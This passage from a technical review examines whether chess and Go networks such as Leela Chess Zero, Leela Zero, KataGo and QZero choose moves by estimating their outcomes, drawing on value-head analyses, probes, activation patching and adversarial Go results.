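which is 0 when the two sets agree and grows as they diverge. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's policy head played imperfectly without search, and that its value head made larger errors in positions it had rarely or never seen. If the value-based probabilities come from the positions after each move, as in Leela's `valuehead` mode, a large divergence has the same ambiguity as the 97.0%. It shows that playing by value would lead to different moves, but not that the network had those values available when it chose.

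### The estimate as an average over moves

Why does the value head still give 21.6% in positions where the policy head misses the win? Sandmann and colleagues answer with the Bellman equation, a standard relation in the theory of sequential decisions. It says that the value of a position under some way of playing is the average of the values after each move, weighted by how often the player makes that move:

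$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

All values are from the point of view of the player to move in $s$. If that player makes a winning move a quarter of the time and a losing move otherwise, the position's value is a 25% chance of winning, even though perfect play would always win.

For the forgotten puzzles, the researchers ran the value head on the position after each legal move and weighted the results by the policy head's probabilities. They also sorted the moves by Stockfish's evaluation, measured in pawns.

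| Moves | Share of policy | Chance of winning afterward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 points |
| Level (−0.5 to +0.5) | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3 |
| Slightly better (+0.5 to +2) | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1 |
| Slightly worse (−2 to −0.5) | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6 |
| Losing (below −2) | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 |
| Other winning moves | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3 |
| All | 100% | | 23.0 |

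The sum, 23.0%, is close to the value head's own estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the sum comes from the solution, which still has an average probability of 16.9%. So Leela's estimated chance of winning is consistent with the probability it still gives to playing the solution.

The two estimates match less closely for other outcomes. In forgotten puzzles, the chance of a loss is 36.3% by the direct estimate and 41.1% by the sum. In solved puzzles, the chance of a win is 63.0% by the direct estimate and 70.4% by the sum. The value head's direct estimates lean toward draws, perhaps because the outcome is less clear before the move than after it.

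An average over thousands of puzzles can also hide large differences in each one. Sandmann and colleagues publish full figures for six forgotten puzzles, which is enough to work out the sum for each:

| Solution | Probability from policy head | Chance of winning from the sum | Chance of winning from value head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Pawn to g5 | 11.2% | 11.6% | 1.8% |
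| Rook takes g4 | 12.1% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Queen takes c8 | 28.7% | 28.9% | 12.3% |
| Rook takes g7 | 31.6% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Queen takes b1 | 36.0% | 35.8% | 8.3% |

The value head's estimate is well below the sum in all six. Since the averages over all 8,648 puzzles nearly agree, the estimate must be above the sum in many others. The six are illustrations rather than a random sample, but they show that the Bellman relation can fail badly in a single position. Publishing the difference for every puzzle would show how common such failures are.

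### What external search does with the same positions

T82's policy head learned to copy a search, so avoiding the sacrifice in a forgotten puzzle would not be a mistake by the standards of training if the search would also have avoided it. To check this, the researchers ran the self-play search on each puzzle, using T82 and the settings that had produced its training games. The solution received 93.1% of the search's visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. Training would therefore have pushed the policy head strongly toward the correct move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did.

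In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of solved ones, the policy after layer 13 was closer to the search's visit shares than the final policy was. This is consistent with T82's later layers changing the policy in a way that usually helps, even in positions where the change does harm.

The same result changes what the Bellman match means, because the value head was trained on games in which the search chose the moves, not the policy head alone. If a search that gave the solution 93.1% of its visits also played it 93.1% of the time, the solution alone would contribute about 0.931 × 75.6%, or 70 percentage points, to the chance of winning. The value head's 21.6% is therefore far too low for the kind of game it was trained to predict. Both heads miss what the search would find, by similar amounts on average.

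In actual play, the search corrects most of these errors quickly. The table shows how often the engine plays the solution's first move at different limits on how many positions the search may evaluate. The lower row is for an engine that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 but is otherwise the same.

| Forgotten puzzles | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final policy | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
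| Policy after layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

In the main example, the search first visits moves with a high probability from the policy head, such as the queen move to c8, and finds that they lose. Once it tries the capture on f1, the value head predicts a result of about +1.00, compared with −0.99 for the move to c8. After that, nearly every further visit goes to the capture. The capture's low probability from the policy head only delays its first visit.

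This repair depends on the value head accurately evaluating the position one move later. In 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, the training search missed the solution, although Stockfish confirms that it wins. In most of those, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search soon stopped exploring that move.

### Which explanations remain

T82's value head gives an average estimate of 21.6% at the puzzle positions, far lower than if it usually detected the win. The averages therefore do not fit the simplest explanation of T82's errors, that it evaluates the position as winning but chooses a worse move anyway. There may still be exceptions, because a minority of puzzles with high estimates and a majority with very low ones could also average 21.6%. A middle layer may also contain a higher estimate of winning, which the last layers then lower along with the probability of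 the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to the policy head. Applying it to the value head as well would show whether the estimate of winning and the probability of the correct move fall at the same layer.

The results also rule out a strong form of the evaluation view for these positions. In this form, the shared layers compute, within one forward pass, the same estimate for each move that the value head gives after that move, and the policy head favours the moves with the best estimates. If this were true, the policy head would favour the solution over its actual choice in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. In the main example, the comparing network from the beginning, which multiplies each predicted result by 5, would give the capture on f1 about 20,000 times the probability of the queen move. T82 instead gives the queen move more than 6 times the probability of the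 capture.

Weaker forms of the view are still possible. T82 might estimate the result of each move less accurately than the value head does after the move is played. Sacrifices usually fail, so a low estimate is reasonable when the network can't determine whether one works. Cautious estimates of this kind would produce the same quiet moves, the same shift toward safety in the late layers and the same recovery when researchers reduce the caution. A rule that lowers the score of risky moves without estimating their results would have the same effects. The forgotten puzzles therefore don't show whether T82 chooses moves using overly pessimistic estimates of the result or applies a rule that favors safe moves.

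A third possibility is that the value head's estimate only reflects what the policy head is likely to do. That would explain why 21.6% and 23.0% are close. But the value head does not receive the policy head's output, so any agreement must come from the shared layers or from what both heads learned in training. The six worked puzzles are also evidence against a simple calculation of this kind. Even a perfect match would not show whether the estimate affects the move choice, because an estimate that only reflected the policy's likely moves would have no influence on them.

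Researchers could help narrow this down fairly easily by recording the value head's estimate during the steering that recovers 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. That steering takes place at layer 13, so the altered activations pass through the last shared layer and reach both heads. If the estimated chance of winning rises along with the solution's probability, the two heads probably use the same assessment of the sacrifice. If the estimate stays near 21.6%, caution affects the policy head through a separate route.

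Nobody has yet run the decisive experiment, which is to change T82's internal estimate of the result of one candidate move and check whether its choice follows. Forgotten puzzles are unusually well suited to this because the policy gives the better move a lower probability in them. A probe that still identified the better result there would have detected something other than the policy's preference, and its direction would be a natural choice for steering. If raising the estimate for the sacrifice made T82 play it as predicted, without making it more aggressive in general, the network's choice would have passed the steering test in those positions.

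## What the evidence from Go networks adds

Most experiments on look-ahead use chess puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Go is a useful second case because it has long forced sequences whose result depends on stones on the far side of the board. It also has a score, so a program that maximises only its chance of winning may play differently from one that also maximises its winning margin. However, researchers have studied the internals of Go networks much less, and none of this work directly tests whether the policy head chooses moves by their expected result.

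In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. At the end, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the surrounded ones are their territory. White usually gets 7.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second. In life-and-death problems, the player has to work out whether a group can escape capture. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

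In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends the group to get a second, and the attacker takes that away too. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the group is captured. The group can escape if a defending stone, called a ladder breaker, is already on the path.

### Predicting what a commentator will mention

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked inside Go networks for the concepts players use when they discuss a game. They collected 10,000 games with comments from volunteer reviewers and used the 9,524 played on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term. They also wrote rules to detect cuts,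 eyes, ladders and walls on the board, defining a wall, for example, as four stones of one colour in a row.

The study probed two policy networks. One had learned to copy the moves in 228,000 games and played like a fairly good amateur. The other came from ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program that learned by playing itself, like AlphaGo Zero. Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a position whose comment contains the term higher than one whose comment doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

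| Term | Meaning | Move-copying network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | The opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | A repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Require an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The probes for Go terms averaged only about 0.7, partly because commentators rarely mention what is obvious to both players. Probes for the patterns that the rules detected averaged 0.96 and 0.98. Probes predicted these patterns best from early layers and the commentators' terms best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues infer that the later layers encode something closer to the abstract ideas in the comments.

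The controls were 60 ordinary words and a network with random parameters, and the Go terms on the trained network were clearly easier to predict than either. But "opponents", one of the ordinary words, scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts. Probes for Go terms could benefit from similar correlations. For instance, fuseki means the opening, so a probe could predict it well by counting stones.

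Across all the words, the two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97, although one network learned only to copy moves and the other learned from the results of its own games. A network can apparently encode these concepts about equally well without training on who wins, so finding them in a network is not evidence that it plays to win. Tomlin and colleagues make no claim about whether either network uses the concepts.

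### How Leela Zero's network judges a ladder

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) went beyond probes and intervened on Leela Zero, the open-source Go program that Leela Chess Zero's developers started from. Leela Zero's network has to evaluate ladders itself, because its input shows only the last eight positions and whose turn it is. KataGo is stronger, but its input already marks which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder.

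Du made 50 pairs of boards with the attacker to move. The boards in each pair were the same except that one had a ladder breaker. Without the breaker, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With it, the probability fell to 3.4%.

To find out where this difference comes from, Du used activation patching, copying activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. The effect of a patch is

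$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the ladder move. A patch with no influence scores 0%, and one that accounts for the whole difference scores 100%.

Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks and 256 channels, each holding one number for every intersection. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which would take the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. As in AlphaZero's chess network, information travels at most two intersections per block. In one of Du's examples, information needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder move, and by then channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards. So the network detects the breaker about as early as it can.

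In the Go forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela distinguishes what the policy network can detect without search from what the external search has to play out, which can take about 60 moves. Five blocks are very few for a sequence that long, so they seem unlikely to play out a ladder move by move. Channel 118 also stays almost the same when one of the attacker's stones is moved so that there is no ladder, although the move probabilities change completely. The channel therefore seems to indicate that a stone is in the way, and later blocks must combine this with information about whether there is a ladder.

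This looks more like a heuristic than look-ahead. The network is also much less accurate on ladders that start unusually short or long, which Du attributes to played-out ladders being rare in the training games. A longer start leaves fewer moves to work out, so a procedure that followed the ladder step by step should do better on it.

But the results don't rule out look-ahead. The early blocks might compute the outcome of any ladder running in that direction, whether or not there is one. Du used only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone. Harder positions, such as those where the attacker can capture the breaker along the way, would better distinguish a detector for stones on a diagonal from a calculation of the ladder's outcome. Most of the computation that produces channel 118 is also still unexplained, since the 154 components Du identified as important for forming it recover only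 about 40% of its effect.

### What the policy and value heads read

Du measured the effect of channel 118 only on the policy head, so we don't know whether patching it also changes the estimated chance of winning. Jenner and colleagues checked both outputs in T82. Du studied Leela Zero's value head separately by examining its weights.

The policy head combines the 256 channels into two maps of the board and mostly copies their numbers to the corresponding moves. Channel 166, one of the main contributors, already resembles the final move probabilities after the first block. The value head combines the channels into a single map, which feeds 256 hidden units. Only six of these units noticeably raise the estimated chance of winning, and 49 lower it. The intersections that raise and lower the estimate form two offset checkerboard patterns, which nobody has explained.

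The policy and value heads use different combinations of the same channels. In the last layer, a move's score depends mainly on the activations at its own intersection, while the value head adds up information from the whole board. An earlier layer could still use an estimate of the chance of winning to influence the scores of individual moves, but examining the heads' weights can't show whether it does.

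The move "pass" is an exception to the policy head's simple layout because it belongs to no intersection. The head calculates the score for passing mostly from one edge of the board, with a small contribution from a row near the opposite edge. Du therefore predicted that certain positions would give passing a higher probability in one orientation than in the others, and found a position where it was two to three times as high. Rotating a Go board can't change the value of passing, so this difference is an error. If the probability came from an estimate of the game's result, that estimate would have to contain the same error.

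In a comment on the study, a user called polytope describes an older network trained only to predict the moves of human players. It had activations that looked to a Go player like predicted territory. In AlphaZero or Leela, an evaluation in the shared layers might exist only to support the value head. The older network had no value head, so it presumably learned to represent territory because doing so helps to predict moves. This modestly supports the weaker version of the evaluation view, in which choosing moves depends in some way on evaluating the position. But the evidence comes from looking at activations rather than changing them. Humans also choose moves with territory in mind, so tracking territory could help a network predict their moves even if it never compares results.

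### Breaking an estimate of winning into patterns

If an evaluation consists of many patterns, it might be possible to list them. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried this with KataGo's estimate of White's chance of winning. They expressed the estimate as log-odds and recorded how it changed as they removed stones from the board.

Take two white stones, A and B, with invented numbers. The estimate is 0 without either stone, 0.2 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 1.1 with both. Separately they add 0.5, so the remaining 0.6 comes from having both together. This is called an AND interaction, and for a set of stones $S$ the general formula is

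$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the estimate with only the stones in $T$ left from the set being studied. Zhou and colleagues added OR interactions, which take effect if any stone in the set is present. Two ladder breakers could produce one, since either is enough to save the group.

The number of combinations doubles with each stone, so the researchers analysed only ten stones per board, five of each colour, and kept the others fixed as background. This still gave about 2,000 possible interactions. They split these into AND and OR interactions in the way that minimised their total strength, which left 80% to 85% of them negligible. The remaining interactions often involved many stones, which makes them hard to understand or to recognise in other games. A further adjustment for positions where one side has many more stones than the other reduced this problem.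 After this adjustment, more than 90% of interactions across 50 positions were weak, leaving about 100 to 250 stronger ones per board.

The professional players who worked on the study could make sense of some results, but others puzzled them. In one position, adding a particular white stone to a combination lowered its value for White, and the players agreed that the stone did little. But in another case, one set of three stones had a value of +1.00 for White, while a set that shared two of those stones had a value of −1.15. In another game, exchanging one stone in a set of four changed its value from +1.34 to −1.71. On its own, the first of these values would raise an even chance of winning for White to 79%, and the second would lower it to 15%. The puzzling results may reflect knowledge that humans lack, or they may be a side effect of removing stones, which creates positions the network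 never saw.

Any function of ten stones can be written as a sum of interactions between them, even one that a program computes by searching to the end of the game, because there are enough terms to match the output on every possible board. The sum therefore doesn't show that KataGo judges positions by adding up patterns. The only finding about KataGo is that few of the interactions are strong. Even this depends partly on the method, which favours few interactions and lets each estimate shift by up to 0.38 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 59%. The breakdown can show which combinations of stones the estimate depends on in a position, but not how the network computes the estimate or whether the policy head uses it.

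KataGo's mistakes are better evidence that its judgement depends on imperfect rules. In the "cyclic attack", an opponent lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new attacker that still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move. In the comment on Du's study, polytope suggests that the network passes partial counts of eyes around the ring and counts some of them more than once, so it treats the group as safe. Nobody has yet found this mechanism in the activations.

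Value networks can also misjudge rare patterns in life-and-death problems. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing White's stones. An AlphaZero-style value network rated one position at +0.99 for White and the next at −0.61 for Black, so it favoured White both times. The study calls these estimates inaccurate and suggests that the pattern was too rare in training.

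In both cases, the error is in the estimate of what will happen. This limits how much external search can correct, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the final position of every line it explores. A program that chooses moves by expected result can still lose if heuristics produce its estimates.

### Ownership and score in KataGo

AlphaZero's value head learns only from the result of each game. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each intersection at the end of the game. Wu (2019) explains why this helps in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, its largest ownership errors are in that corner, so they show where the mistake was, which the result alone can't.

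In training runs of about two days, leaving out both targets made KataGo 190 Elo points weaker. Without them, it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

The three predictions are closely related. If $o_l$ is the expected ownership of intersection $l$, from +1 for Black to −1 for White, Black's expected lead $\mu$ is

$$\mu=\sum_l o_l-\text{komi}$$

KataGo also predicts the uncertainty of the score, $\sigma$. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, Black's chance of winning is about $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\mu$ is Black's expected lead and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 2.5 points gives Black a 60% chance when the uncertainty is 10 points, and more than 99% when it is one point. KataGo's network does not explicitly use this formula. It has separate outputs for ownership, score and result, but its training rewards shared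 layers that encode all three.

This makes a win-probability objective harder to identify. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in KataGo's activations that encodes some estimate, and raising that estimate makes KataGo more likely to choose a move. The direction might represent the chance of winning, the expected score, or the safety of one large group, which are hard to tell apart because they usually rise and fall together.

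KataGo could help separate the effect of winning from the effect of points, because it takes the komi as an input and was trained on games with different komi. Near the end of a game, changing the komi by one point can reverse who is winning without changing the board or the likely owner of any intersection. If the policy head's choice of move changed sharply only when the komi reversed the result, that choice would depend on winning rather than on points alone. Nobody appears to have published this test.

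KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next move, and leaving this out of the two-day runs lowered its strength by 74 Elo points. The network encodes this future move because it is trained to predict it. Neither this prediction nor the ownership map is an input to the program's choice of move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says that such extra outputs serve only to speed up training. The shared layers could still use the same information for the present move, but the gain in strength may come simply from learning better features. KataGo's search does use the predicted score.

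### Why programs give away points when they are ahead

AlphaGo and its successors became known for slack moves, which give up points that a human would keep. A search that counts only wins and losses rates a certain 5-point win the same as a certain 20-point win. Chess programs have the same problem when choosing among winning moves, but in Go it shows up in the score.

Wu changed this by making KataGo's search maximise the sum of two quantities. For a final lead of $x$ points, it is

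$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the score that the network expects at the start of the search. For most of the main training run, $c$ was 0.4. The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards doing better than expected, but by less and less as the score gets further from $x_0$.

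Suppose KataGo expects to win by 21.5 points and considers three moves, all certain to win:

| Final lead | Value if only winning counts | Value in KataGo's search |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 19.5 points | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 5.5 points | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The loss of 0.18 from the last move counts as much in KataGo's search as about 9 percentage points of winning chance, so the search will sometimes choose a move with a slightly higher risk of losing if it gets more points. A narrow win is still always better than a loss, because winning instead of losing is worth 2 and the score part can't change by more than 0.8.

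*SAI* (2019) describes another approach, used in a program that plays on a smaller 9 × 9 board. Its network predicts how the chance of winning would change if one player received bonus points, and the search can use this to favor moves that lead to a larger margin. SAI still made some suboptimal moves when it was ahead, and its developers proposed varying how strongly the search favors a larger margin.

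All this concerns the external search, so a slack move by the whole program is weak evidence of how the policy head chooses. As in chess, the policy head could play slack moves just because it copies the search. KataGo's policy head copies a search that scores moves on both winning and points. So even if it had learned to compare outcomes exactly as this search does, it would be comparing points as well as chances of winning.

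A helpful experiment would be to have the policy heads of Leela Zero and KataGo play out the same won positions without search and count the points they lose. Both should lose fewer points in close games, where each point can decide the result, but KataGo's should also lose fewer than Leela Zero's when far ahead. This would show how far the search's goal carries over to the network's choices, but not how it does so.

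An estimate of the chance of winning could also affect the policy head by influencing the style of play. Strong players often choose simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind. Wu mentions this as one reason to give KataGo's network layers that combine information from the whole board. A network could learn to play this way from a single estimate for the position, without a separate estimate for each move. Because that single estimate isn't move-specific, it would not be a win-probability objective.

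### A Go network that chooses by value

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a Go network with no policy head. In one forward pass, QZero outputs a separate value for each of the 361 intersections and for passing. In games against people, it plays the move with the highest value, without external search. During training, it divides the values by 0.081 and converts them into probabilities with softmax. QZero is therefore a real example of the comparing network described at the beginning.

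QZero reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on an online Go platform. Liu and Wang equate this with an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100, compared with 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network without search. The difference isn't evidence that choosing moves by value works worse, because QZero trained on only seven graphics cards and was still improving after five months. QZero shows that a network can compute a useful value for every move in one forward pass if its training requires it, whereas DeepMind's move-value network for chess needs a separate pass for each move.

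The values are not chances of winning, though. To discourage slack play, Liu and Wang used the reward

$$r=\operatorname{sign}(x)\left(5+2\log_{10}(1+|x|)\right)$$

for a final lead of $x$ points. Turning a loss by half a point into a win by half a point is worth 10.7, and increasing that win to 21.5 points is worth another 2.4. QZero's estimates are encoded, move-specific and steering by construction, but they estimate a mixture of winning and margin.

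QZero would be a good test of the methods that researchers use on Leela, but nobody seems to have tried it. We know that QZero's moves depend on values, but not how its shared layers compute them. If probes and steering failed to find the values inside QZero, a similar failure in Leela or KataGo would mean little.

### Where Go lacks the chess experiments

Recent research has mostly used Go networks as tools. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership map to measure how settled a position is. As a check, it has Leela Zero play 200 games from a position and averages the final ownership of each intersection. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests whether a language model that plays Go can recognise Go terms and judge moves. Neither paper looks for an estimate of the chance of winning in a network's shared layers.

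The main experiments on look-ahead in chess have no published counterpart in Go. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the squares of future moves have a special effect in chess, but Du patched channels across the whole board and did not run a similar test on the intersections of future ladder moves. No one has shown that a Go network represents two lines of play at once, or traced how considerations for and against a move combine, as Lin and colleagues did in BT4. Go also has no large collection like the forgotten puzzles, which let researchers compare a wrong move with the value head's estimates before and after it.

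Du found that Leela Zero mostly keeps information about an intersection in the activations for that intersection, so researchers could patch future moves much as in T82. Ladders would be a good place to start because both players' moves are forced, so researchers can work out in advance where each stone will land.
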